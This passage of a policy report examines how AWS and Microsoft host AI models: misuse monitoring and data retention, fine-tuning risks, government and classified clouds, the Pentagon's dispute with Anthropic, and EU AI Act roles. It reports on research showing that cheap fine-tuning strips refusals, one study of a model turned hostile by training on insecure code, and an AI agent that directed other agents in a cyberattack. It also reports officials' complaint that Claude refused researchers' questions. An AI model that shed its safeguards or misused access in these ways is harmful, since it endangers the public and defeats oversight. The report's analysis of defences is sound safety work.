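OpenAI is developing a similar system, Private Safety Processing. Its software looks for patterns across interactions in text that is kept on the customer's own infrastructure or stored by OpenAI and encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. Customers can choose to share the text if they appeal. OpenAI described the system for customers of its own service, so it is unclear whether Microsoft and Amazon will use it for the GPT models they operate.

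### Terms at the end of 2026

While Anthropic was building its system, it offered eligible customers an exemption that let them use Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal business. On Bedrock, AWS plans to end this exemption on 31 December 2026 and then keep all Fable traffic for up to 30 days. Eligible Bedrock customers therefore have until then to set up Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, unless they are willing to let AWS hold their text. Anthropic's own page gives no end date, but it calls the exemption temporary and reserves the company's right to withdraw it, for example in response to misuse.

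On Bedrock, the current terms come to this:

| Model and arrangement | What is stored | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Nothing | Nobody |
| Most OpenAI models | Flagged traffic, for up to 30 days, in AWS | Automated systems |
| Claude Fable, standard terms | All traffic, for up to 30 days, in AWS | Automated systems; AWS staff may review it |
| Claude Fable, temporary exemption | Nothing | Nobody |
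| Claude Fable, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | All traffic, for 30 days, in the customer's storage | Automated systems and the customer's staff |

Whichever of these rules applies, AWS may still store apparent images of child sexual abuse and report them to the authorities.

Foundry customers have fewer choices. The public beta did not include Foundry, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* described support for it as "coming soon". A company that uses Claude in Foundry with zero data retention has to open a separate Azure subscription for Fable models, because Anthropic applies the retention setting to a whole subscription. A company that cannot accept retention needs the temporary exemption. If the exemption ended before Foundry support arrived, the company would lose access to Fable on Azure.

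The same company might also use GPT models on Foundry, where Microsoft does the monitoring and grants the exemptions, so it would have different rules for two models in one catalogue. Microsoft's exemption for GPT makes its monitoring less accurate, while Anthropic asks the customer to take over the review under its new system. The second approach seems better for the public, since somebody still reads the suspicious conversations. Microsoft could offer the same arrangement to customers who use GPT or Grok.

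### What retained data has caught

Whether a platform can detect misuse without keeping customers' data would be easier to judge if the companies published what their monitoring finds. Anthropic wrote in September that it had seen "substantial evidence of attempted misuse of AI models" over the previous few months, ranging from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks. It gave no count and did not say how many cases it would have missed without the stored text.

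The best example comes from an Anthropic threat report published the same month. Help Net Security describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A check on single requests could easily miss this kind of attack, so the operation is good evidence that the problem is real. It is weaker evidence for the new rule, because Help Net Security does not explain how Anthropic discovered the operation or whether the stored text played any part.

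Anthropic already kept ordinary users' text before June, and the new rule affected only organisations that had zero data retention. An attack that Anthropic found in an ordinary account is therefore weak evidence of how much misuse occurs among banks and hospitals that had the exemption. Those customers are probably less likely to be criminals, although their credentials are attractive to thieves.

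Anthropic publishes figures on its reports of child sexual abuse. From January to June 2026, it made 12,614 reports after matching files against known images, 2,018 after a classifier identified new material, and 193 for other reasons, such as grooming. The first two methods, which produced almost 99% of the reports, work on single files and do not require a month of stored conversations. Fable 5 was also on sale for only three days of that period, so the figures cannot show what the new rule achieved.

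Microsoft and AWS give no figures when they describe how they monitor customers. They may worry that figures would help attackers, but a yearly total of suspended accounts would reveal little about how to avoid detection. That total still would not be enough to justify keeping customers' data, because it would mix cases a classifier could have caught on its own with cases found only through the stored text.

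Enterprise Frontier Safeguards could produce much better evidence. Customers review each alert and report back to Anthropic, so Anthropic could publish how many alerts they confirmed, how many were false, and how many of the confirmed cases contained no request that the ordinary classifier had flagged. Many such cases would give AWS a strong reason to keep all traffic from OpenAI's most capable models too. If there were almost none, AWS could store only flagged traffic from Fable, as it already does for GPT models, and miss very little misuse.

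## Who answers for a hosted model that a customer has fine-tuned

Monitoring is meant to catch customers who try to get past a model's refusals. A customer may also weaken those refusals, sometimes without knowing it, by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on the customer's own examples. The insurer from the earlier examples might supply 500 old claims letters, each paired with a summary its staff wrote, so that the model learns the house style. The original developer has never tested the resulting model.

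### What customers can change

Microsoft offers three training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts with the answers it wants. In direct preference optimisation, the customer supplies a better and a worse answer to each prompt. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training pushes the model towards answers that score well.

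The choice of models is narrower than either platform's catalogue. By mid-2026, Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* and AWS's *Fine-tune open-weight models using OpenAI-compatible APIs* listed these hosted models:

| Service | Models that customers can tune | Method | Where the tuned weights sit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry, OpenAI models | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, o4-mini, GPT-5 with restrictions | All three, depending on the model | Microsoft's servers, for that customer only |
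| Foundry, open-weight models | Ministral-3B, Qwen-32B, Llama 3.3 70B, gpt-oss-20b | Supervised | Microsoft's servers, for that customer only |
| Foundry managed compute | A wider range, but no OpenAI models | Customer's choice | Machines the customer rents |
| Bedrock | Claude 3 Haiku; Llama 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 | Training on the customer's examples | AWS's servers, for that customer only |
| Bedrock, reinforcement fine-tuning | gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3 32B | Reinforcement, with the customer's own scoring rule | AWS's servers, for that customer only |

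The list omits Grok and every Claude model after Claude 3 Haiku, which dates from March 2024. GPT-5 is the most capable model on the list, and Microsoft described its release for fine-tuning in May 2026 as "gated", which suggests that customers need approval. These limits matter because a model without refusals can reveal only the knowledge it contains, and most of these models contain much less than the ones that worry governments.

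When a customer tunes Claude 3 Haiku, Bedrock makes a separate copy that only this customer can use, according to AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024). Anthropic sees neither the training data nor the tuned copy. Microsoft tells its customers that "these are your models that stay in your tenant", meaning their own area of Azure. An insurer that tunes a model on its letters cannot open the weights to see what the letters changed, even though Microsoft's wording sounds like ownership and an owner might expect to answer for what it owns.

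A platform may also go on selling fine-tuning after the developer has stopped. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its self-serve fine-tuning closed to new customers on 7 May 2026, and existing customers will lose the ability to start jobs on 6 January 2027. By contrast, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, by a Microsoft employee who writes as davevoutila (2026), promised existing customers more time to train those two models and said that from April Foundry would be the only place to do so. It also said that hundreds of customers had processed trillions of tokens with their tuned versions. OpenAI gives no reason for its withdrawal, which may be purely commercial. Still, a developer that no longer runs such a service has less reason to study how it goes wrong.

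### What the platforms screen

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written when GPT-4o was among its newest tunable models, describes two automatic checks. Before training, software searches the customer's examples for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and the job fails if any exceed a fixed severity. After training, software holds simulated conversations with the new model and measures how often it gives harmful answers in the same four categories. If the rate is too high, the customer can't deploy the model. Customers can't change either limit, even if Microsoft allows them to loosen the filter on a model in use. Microsoft's newer instructions still mention safety evaluations, which must finish before a customer who has paused a training job can use the resulting model.

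Once the tuned model is running, Microsoft filters its prompts and answers and monitors it for abuse, as it does for the original.

The four categories leave out hacking and weapons. If the insurer's model no longer refused to explain how to make a nerve agent, the check might catch it only if the answers also counted as violent. Microsoft keeps only the evaluation's verdict, deployable or not. That helps protect the customer's privacy, but a model whose refusals have weakened, though still just within the limit, gets the same verdict as one that hasn't changed.

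The check on training data also stops some harmless projects. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, asked for help on Microsoft's forum because the company had rejected her organisation's data for violence. She was building a classifier, which needs examples of violent text to learn to recognise it, and she wrote that the flagged examples were essential.

AWS also tests the finished model. It tells customers that a fine-tuning job can fail because of its automated tests of the model's answers, and that it may bill them for the failed job, which Microsoft would not do. AWS's *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization* advises customers to set up their own alerts for jailbreak prompts in training files. The insurer could use such an alert to catch an employee who slipped bad examples in among the letters, but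 it wouldn't help against a customer who put them there on purpose.

Reinforcement fine-tuning needs a different check, one that covers the customer's scoring rule as well as the prompts, because the rule shapes the model just as much. Checks on training don't cover imported models, because customers may already have tuned them elsewhere, as AWS's *Encryption of imported custom models* confirms.

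### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests late in training, after it has learned from an enormous amount of text what a nerve agent is. Safety training leaves most of that knowledge in place. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that it mainly affects the first few words of the model's answer. A model that starts with an apology goes on to refuse, but a model that begins any other way tends to answer the request.

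Each of the insurer's 500 letters shows the model doing what the prompt asks rather than declining. Training on them adjusts the weights to make helpful openings more likely. The same weights produce refusals, so those can become rarer, even if the letters contain nothing harmful.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning can make a model give more harmful answers, even when the training data is ordinary. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 330 harmful requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. Training on ten openly harmful examples cost less than 20 cents and raised the share of harmful answers from about 2% to almost 90% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from under 1% to about half for Llama 2. Training fresh copies on a popular collection of ordinary instructions raised the share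 from about 6% to about 32% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from under 1% to about 16% for Llama 2.

Both models are now obsolete, and a screen like Microsoft's should reject ten openly harmful examples. The result for harmless data is more troubling because such data contains nothing for a screen to find. Microsoft tells customers that ten examples, the minimum it accepts, are too few to noticeably influence a model's responses. It is probably referring to how well a model does its task, but ten examples were enough to weaken the models' refusals.

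### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Newer models still have this problem. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. The tuned model then gave hostile or dangerous answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. Insecure code is not violent, sexual or hateful, so a screen for Microsoft's four categories would be unlikely to catch it. The tuned model still refused most plainly harmful requests, so it could have passed a test that counts only refusals.

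In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) deliberately removed refusals from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, using commercial fine-tuning services as well as open weights. The tuned models gave detailed answers to requests about weapons and cyberattacks, whereas earlier attempts had often made the model worse at everything. Claude 3 Haiku is the only Claude model that Bedrock lets customers tune, so the finding very probably applies to a model AWS sells.

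A Microsoft team reported in *GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich et al., 2026) that reinforcement training on a single, fairly mild prompt was enough to strip the safeguards from 15 open-weight models. For gpt-oss-20b, the rate of harmful answers on a standard test covering 44 kinds of request rose from 13% to 93%, although the training prompt covered only one kind. Microsoft and Amazon both let customers fine-tune this model on their platforms.

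The last two studies describe what a determined person can do rather than what happens to an ordinary customer. The 2023 evidence on harmless data is closer to the insurer's situation, but it concerns older models and general instructions. Training on a narrow set of claims letters might do more damage or less. Microsoft could settle much of this from its own records, since it has the results for every job it evaluated. The share of jobs that pass the first check but fail the second would show how often data that looks clean produces an unsafe model.

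There are partial defences. Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that mixing examples of refusals into the training data helped, though it did not fully restore the original behaviour. Qi, Panda and colleagues got better protection with a training method that limits how much the first few words of an answer can change. A platform can build either defence into its service without asking customers to do anything. Classifiers outside the model are sturdier still, because fine-tuning doesn't change them. But customers on rented machines often have no classifier, and some Foundry customers have permission to loosen theirs.

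### A customer's job and Microsoft's threshold

Microsoft's default threshold of about 3.3 × 10^24 operations covers only retraining that Microsoft does itself. Suppose it also covered customers' jobs and the insurer chose Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters. At six operations per parameter, a job would take 420 billion operations for each token the model trains on.

Microsoft suggests at least 500 examples for a model that a business will rely on. If each has 1,000 tokens and the model goes through them three times, it trains on 1.5 million tokens, which takes about 6.3 × 10^17 operations. The table compares this with the smallest job Microsoft accepts and with one that fills its largest permitted file, 512 megabytes, at about four characters per token:

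| Job, with three passes through the data | Tokens trained on | Operations | Threshold ÷ job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 examples of 1,000 tokens | 30,000 | 1.3 × 10^16 | 260 million |
| 500 examples of 1,000 tokens | 1.5 million | 6.3 × 10^17 | 5 million |
| One full 512 MB file | 384 million | 1.6 × 10^20 | 20,000 |

The insurer's job is about 5 million times below the threshold, and even the full file is more than 10,000 times below it. These estimates overstate the computation, because Microsoft uses low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, saving perhaps a third of the work. Reinforcement fine-tuning takes more computation because the model writes many answers for each prompt, but even a hundred times more would leave the insurer 50,000 times below the threshold.

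A customer would have to train Llama 3.3 on about 8 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. That would cost more than $13 million at Microsoft's lowest listed price of $1.70 per million tokens, compared with a few dollars for the insurer's job.

The amount of computation used in fine-tuning is a fair proxy for new abilities. A company that fine-tunes a model with a third of the computation used in its original training, the threshold in EU guidance on modified models, may well have taught it something its developer never tested. But computation is a nearly useless proxy for lost safeguards, because the dangerous knowledge is already in the model and a tiny fine-tuning job can uncover it. The researchers at Microsoft needed only one prompt to do this. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because one low enough to cover fine-tuning on ten examples would cover every customer, including the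 harmless ones.

A rule could be based on the model's behaviour, comparing how often it refuses before and after fine-tuning. Microsoft's framework already includes part of this idea, since the company reassesses its own models when customers become able to fine-tune them. Microsoft also wants its testers to have resources similar to those of the attackers they imitate, which for any tunable model now include an Azure account and a few dollars.

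### Dividing the duty

Suppose the insurer uses its fine-tuned model in a chat window for claimants, and a claimant gets it to explain how to make a dangerous chemical, which the original model would have refused to do.

On paper, the customer has the weakest excuse, because it chose the data and the use, and AWS makes customers responsible for whatever they generate on Bedrock. This is fair for mistakes the insurer could have foreseen, such as summaries that leave out the date of an accident. It is less fair here, because few insurers would guess that training on claims letters can affect a model's answers about chemistry, and the model had just passed the platform's check. If the customer removed the refusals deliberately, holding it responsible protects no one until after the harm.

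The developer decides whether customers may fine-tune its model, and it can train the model to keep its refusals after tuning. It is reasonable to hold Anthropic responsible for both with Claude 3 Haiku, but Anthropic cannot inspect customers' tuned copies because it has no access to them. The developer of an open-weight model makes its decision when it publishes the weights, and anyone can now fine-tune Llama without Meta's or Amazon's involvement.

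The platform is the only party that holds both versions. It could put the same few hundred harmful requests to each, including some on weapons and hacking, and stop the deployment if refusals had dropped sharply. This would take little compute. At two operations per parameter for each token, generating 500-token answers to 500 questions on Llama 3.3 would take around 3.5 × 10^16 operations, roughly a twentieth of what the insurer's training job used, plus the compute for grading. Even when the model passes, the platform should tell the customer how much refusals fell, so that a customer like the insurer could decide to keep the filter strict or keep the model away from the public.

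I would not expect such a test to catch everything. Betley and colleagues' model would have done well on it, and an attacker could look for a way to hide the damage until someone uses a particular phrase. But the test would catch the accidental cases, which are probably far more common and are where the customer most needs somebody else to look.

In its framework, Amazon recognises the danger for its own models and lists, among its safety measures, training that makes them "resilient to malicious customer fine-tuning efforts". It gives no figures for how well this works, and the word "malicious" leaves out cases like the insurer's letters. The framework offers even less for other companies' models. Customers can fine-tune Nova Pro, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.3 through the same Bedrock service, but Amazon's promise covers only Nova Pro. For the other two, customers have whatever resilience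 Anthropic or Meta built in, along with AWS's automated tests and general abuse detection.

Amazon can't retrain Claude to be more resilient, so it couldn't just extend the promise. Before offering a model for tuning, it could measure resilience by trying to remove a test copy's refusals on a customer's likely budget. If this was easy, it could limit tuning to customers it had checked, as Microsoft appears to do for GPT-5, or require its classifiers to stay on for every tuned copy.

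None of this applies when a customer rents only servers and fine-tunes an open-weight model on them. The customer runs both the training and the model, and could do the same on its own hardware. The customer is therefore almost solely responsible for the result, and the platform's role is limited to acting on evidence of abuse it receives.

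## Who controls safeguards in government, sovereign and classified clouds

A customer that fine-tunes an open-weight model on rented machines takes on most of the safety work itself. Governments can end up in a similar position even with a closed model such as Claude, because they buy versions of the cloud that restrict outside access. Microsoft and Amazon run government regions, separate data centres for public bodies and their contractors. They also offer sovereign clouds, which local staff operate under local law, and classified networks, which have no connection to the public internet. All three limit who can see what a model is doing, which protects customers' secrets but leaves fewer people able to notice misuse.

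### Government regions

AWS GovCloud (US) holds sensitive but unclassified data. According to AWS, US citizens operate it in the United States, and its Bedrock catalogue includes Claude, GPT, Grok, Llama, Nova and Nvidia's Nemotron. AWS promises "Zero Operator Access", meaning neither its own staff nor the model developer's can reach prompts, answers or weights during inference. The hardware isolates inference and checks that nobody has altered the software running it. Agencies can set up Guardrails, AWS's optional filters, to block certain topics or remove personal details.

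AWS's promise about operators applies only "during inference," so AWS could still store text and review it later. Claude Fable 5.1 reached GovCloud on 1 September 2026, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's new frontier model is now available* (2026). AWS's published retention rules require human review for that model and list no exception for GovCloud, though AWS warns that its services can vary by region. An agency that read only the promise about operators could easily miss the possibility of human review.

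The US government vets how well these services protect information, so a model that could explain how to make a nerve agent might still pass. In June it approved OpenAI's and Nvidia's models in GovCloud for sensitive civilian and defence data, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

Anthropic decides who gets access to its most dangerous model, a control that works even when the company cannot see the prompts. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is now available in GovCloud to American public-sector security teams that pass Anthropic's checks and meet further conditions. Some organisations in an earlier pilot reported at least 129,000 confirmed software flaws in four months. Anthropic has not published how serious the flaws were or how many the organisations repaired.

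Microsoft sells OpenAI models directly in Azure Government. Content filters are on by default, as in the commercial service, and customers can apply to modify them. But Microsoft has not enabled all of its abuse monitoring there, and it makes customers responsible for "reasonable technical and operational measures" to detect and limit misuse. Microsoft does not say in its notice which features are missing. Commercial customers must qualify before Microsoft relaxes its monitoring, but every Azure Government customer starts with less.

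A county tax office may struggle with the extra work that a large defence contractor can probably manage. If someone stole the key to its chatbot, the county might have nobody to notice an attack split into harmless-looking requests.

### Sovereign clouds

The AWS European Sovereign Cloud opened in January 2026 with data centres in Brandenburg, Germany. Fröhlich and Söldner's *AWS Sovereign Cloud* describes a separate company under German law whose operating staff all work in the European Union. In Constellation Research's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud available with EU AWS Local Zones on deck*, an AWS manager said that these employees can do their operational work only while physically in an EU country.

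Its range of models has grown slowly. In May, Amazon promised Nova 2 Lite and open-weight models from OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI. In September it added Gemma 4, a family of open-weight models from Google. *AWS, 유럽 소버린 클라우드에 구글 '젬마4' 정식 제공* (최, 2026) calls Gemma 4 the first open-weight family there. Neither report lists Claude or OpenAI's closed GPT models among the additions.

Prompts to Gemma 4 stay in Brandenburg. AWS doesn't store them by default, but it may keep some text from certain models to detect abuse. These rules are close to those of ordinary Bedrock, and the only differences AWS lists are in which models and features are available. Any AWS employee who had to examine a customer's text would presumably be in the EU.

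Microsoft relies partly on local partners. Bleu, a joint venture of Orange and Capgemini, offers Microsoft's cloud to French public bodies, and Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of SAP, does the same in Germany. These companies are more independent of Microsoft than AWS's German company is of Amazon. They would still depend on Microsoft for software updates and on OpenAI for a better version of any GPT model they ran.

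### Classified networks

Bedrock became available in AWS's Top Secret cloud in January 2025 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AWS promised not to keep customers' text or share it with developers (*Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, 2025). Bedrock reached the Secret region in November with Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5 (a version of Claude for government), Amazon's Nova Lite and a model that helps software search text (*Amazon Bedrock is now available*, 2025).

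In December 2026 Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) announced that customers could run Claude in their own data centres on equipment that AWS supplies and manages. According to UA.News' *AWS cloud service to allow running Claude model in data centers*, new hardware prevents both AWS and Anthropic from reading prompts, answers or uploaded files. This was one reason Anthropic agreed to such an arrangement for the first time.

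| Setting | Hosted models | Who can see use | Who can update the model or switch it off | Filters and human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS GovCloud | Claude, GPT, Grok, Llama, Nemotron | Customer; AWS for models that require review | AWS, using the developer's new versions | Customer can add filters; review depends on the model |
| Azure Government | OpenAI models | Customer; Microsoft sees less than in its commercial service | Microsoft | Filters on by default; less monitoring |
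| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Gemma 4; more open-weight models promised | Customer; AWS for some models | AWS's staff in the EU | Much the same as commercial Bedrock |
| AWS Secret and Top Secret | Claude | Customer | AWS; Anthropic can supply a new version | AWS keeps no text to review |
| AWS equipment in a customer's data centre | Claude | Customer | AWS, which manages the equipment | Neither company can read the text |

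An analyst at a defence agency might ask Claude, on a classified network, to sort phone records, match numbers to names and write a short profile of each person. This is ordinary intelligence work if those people are foreign soldiers, but it could be part of the mass surveillance that Anthropic's terms forbid if they are American protesters. The requests might look almost identical in both cases. Neither Anthropic nor AWS's ordinary monitoring team would see them, and the analyst's superiors, who would, may have ordered the work.

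This is a problem for every view of who should be responsible. Anthropic and AWS cannot enforce rules against conduct they never learn about, and a government can hardly rely on AWS to police it. The remaining safeguards are the contract, the customer's own overseers and the model's training to refuse. That training is part of the weights, so it works even when nobody is monitoring use, but it is crude. Claude cannot reliably tell whose phone records it is reading, so it may refuse lawful work or help with unlawful work.

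An agency could improve on this by keeping full logs inside the classified network. Software could search them for suspicious patterns, and an inspector general, whose office is separate from the unit using the model, could review anything flagged. This resembles Anthropic's system for businesses that keep their own text, except that the reviewer would be less likely to have ordered the misuse.

### The Pentagon's demand

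In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to give up its remaining limits. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion, Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still ruled out "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.

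On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a significant supply chain risk, a finding that lets the department keep a supplier's products out of its systems and its contractors' work. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

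The department had a serious argument that courts and elected officials already decide what the military may do, and that a commander cannot negotiate with a supplier in the middle of an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), officials told the court that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms. The officials worried that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during active operations.

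A defender of Anthropic's limits could reply that "lawful" is a weak safeguard when the law is older than the technology. Compiling profiles of a million people once required so many clerks that surveillance was limited even where no statute restricted it. This argument is strongest for classified work, where the public may never learn how officials interpret the law. But it supports new legislation at least as much as leaving the decision to a company.

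The limits themselves may not have been the whole obstacle. OpenAI, whose models have replaced Claude in some military work, says its defence contracts also rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. The contracts also exclude high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI's published principles say that companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone", and it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses. That suggests more deference to the government, but the short published wording doesn't make clear who decides whether a particular use breaks the limits.

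### Two court rulings

The department had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each use in a different court. In August a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic in one case. The judge found that the designation was invalid under the statute and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking publicly, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an account of both cases by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

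On 25 September the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia ruled two to one against Anthropic on the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA). Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the definition of a supply chain risk in the California case's statute concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while FASCSA's covers manipulation by "any person". The majority held that FASCSA does not require hostile intent, but Judge Henderson, who dissented, thought that it did.

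The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude Gov after delivery. The majority found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. On Mondaq's reading, the court accepted that Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic could never reach the installed copy. This is awkward for anyone who hopes developers will build lasting safeguards into models for classified use. Those are the only safeguards that work without an outside observer, and the department can cite them as a reason to exclude the model.

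A supporter of the ruling would say that the department is entitled to buy tools that do what it needs, and that Anthropic can sell to others. That persuasively defends choosing another supplier, but it does less to justify a designation that also reaches contractors. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer worries about how far the reasoning extends, and asks whether a cloud provider would become a supply chain risk by saying it would cut off a customer that did not pay its bills.

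Microsoft suspended services to an Israeli defence ministry unit for breaking its terms on surveillance. If it threatened to do the same to a Pentagon unit, the department could argue under the D.C. Circuit's Anthropic ruling that Microsoft was limiting a system the department needed. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says more generally that the government could now use FASCSA against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operations. Platforms such as Microsoft and Amazon may therefore be more reluctant to enforce their rules on the government, the customer with the most power to do harm.

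Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Full courts rarely grant such requests, but Morse (2026) argued two days later, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that a rehearing was likely because the same court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court acts, the FASCSA designation stands and the California injunction blocks only the other designation.

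### Claude on sale after the designation

The Pentagon went ahead with the removal. On 10 September, eight days after the 180-day period ended, Under Secretary Emil Michael said that about 90% of its classified work had moved off Claude (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said users of Maven, a military data system from Palantir, preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok much faster. Michael had an interest in presenting the change as a success. Microsoft's tests had found several commercial versions of Grok easier than other models to talk out of their refusals, though the military uses specially tuned models that may behave differently.

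Michael also said that, regardless of its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon had been wrong to depend on a single model. AWS uses the same argument to sell its catalogue, telling agencies that access to several developers' models keeps a mission running when one model becomes unavailable. This is sound advice for customers, but it weakens each developer's bargaining position, because an agency that dislikes Claude's limits can switch to another model through the same service with little work. A limit that every developer accepted, or that Congress wrote into law, would survive this competition much better than one company's terms.

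Both platforms kept selling Claude elsewhere after the designation. Microsoft made Claude generally available in Foundry in June, three months after Hegseth's decision. AWS added Fable 5.1 to GovCloud the day before the Pentagon's 180 days expired, and later added Mythos 5.2. GovCloud is the first region where approved customers can use Mythos on data covered by American arms export rules, which commonly apply in the defence industry.

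A defence contractor can therefore buy Claude from AWS in a region built for sensitive government work but be unable to use it on a Pentagon contract. According to Mondaq, contractors have no duty to remove Claude until a contracting officer tells them to in writing. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says some contracts may require them to identify and report their use of it. Selling Claude to customers outside the Pentagon is lawful and useful, but in practice contractors have to work out where the restriction begins.

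### European calls for sovereign AI

The June export control order, which barred foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, alarmed European politicians for a different reason. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it, Nolan reported. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, called the episode a "wake-up call". In Britain, Al Carns, a member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers were using Fable 5 when it disappeared.

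Sovereign hosting would have done little to keep Fable 5 running. Even if a French hospital could have used the model in Amazon's Brandenburg data centre, the order would have applied, because it covered foreigners wherever they were. The location of the servers and the citizenship of the operators would not have mattered. AWS's German staff could perhaps have left the model on, but only by defying their American parent company and probably breaching its contract with Anthropic. CCS Insight's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud Launch* says many buyers are asking whether a provider headquartered outside Europe can make sovereignty credible, through practical limits on legal reach and operational control as well as through policy.

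It would have helped more with privacy, because AWS can give an American court little if it stores no text. However, Fable's 30-day retention rule would have weakened this protection.

An open-weight model would have protected the hospital much better against a shutdown. Google released Gemma 4 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone run and modify it, so the hospital could have kept a copy on its own machines whatever the US government ordered. But the most capable Gemma 4 model that AWS offers there has 31 billion parameters and is a poor substitute for Fable 5 on difficult work. Google also could not have recalled the model if someone had found a serious flaw.

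A severe flaw in a closed model would also have been more dangerous if Europe had been independent of the United States. If Europe had run its own copy of Fable 5, Anthropic's new classifier would have protected European users only after the local operator installed it, and someone in Europe would have had to decide whether the flaw justified a shutdown in the meantime. A country that runs its own models needs people who can judge when to switch one off. Britain already had some of them at its AI Security Institute, which had tested Fable 5 before launch. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, nevertheless responded to the June episode by criticising Britain for putting safety ahead of building its own AI.

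## What the law requires of those who host and distribute models

Most new AI laws regulate the company that trained a model, so Amazon has duties under them for its own Nova models and almost none for the Claude and DeepSeek models it sells. Older laws on internet intermediaries and faulty products fill part of the gap. Lawmakers wrote the intermediary rules for services that host other people's web pages, and courts have only begun to decide how they apply to a service that generates its own answers.

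### Roles in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats models and systems separately. Claude is a model, while the insurer's claims tool is a system because it adds a screen, instructions and a connection to the insurer's files. The Act calls a model "general-purpose" if it can competently do many different tasks. As a working rule, the European Commission, the EU's executive, counts a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can produce language, or make images or video from text. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk". The provider of a model with systemic risk must test it for severe dangers, reduce those dangers, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

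A system is high-risk if it does certain sensitive jobs, such as sorting job applications or pricing health insurance. Which rules a company must follow depends on its role and on whether it deals in a model or a system:

| Role | Who holds it | Duties for general-purpose models | Duties for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Develops a model or system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name | Yes | Yes, the heaviest |
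| Downstream provider | Builds a system around a model, whoever made the model | No | Yes |
| Distributor | Makes someone else's system available in the EU | No | Yes, mostly checks |
| Deployer | Uses a system in its own work | No | Yes |
| Downstream modifier | Changes someone else's model | Only if the change is large enough to make it a provider | Separate rules apply |

The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, limits the term "distributor" to companies that make an "AI system" available, so it does not cover Microsoft when it sells Grok, which is a model. The definition of an importer has the same limit. If the distributor rules covered models, Microsoft would have to check each developer's compliance documents and hold back any model it had reason to think broke the rules. Supporters of platform duties want roughly this, and from December 2027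 the EU will require it of companies that resell recruitment software.

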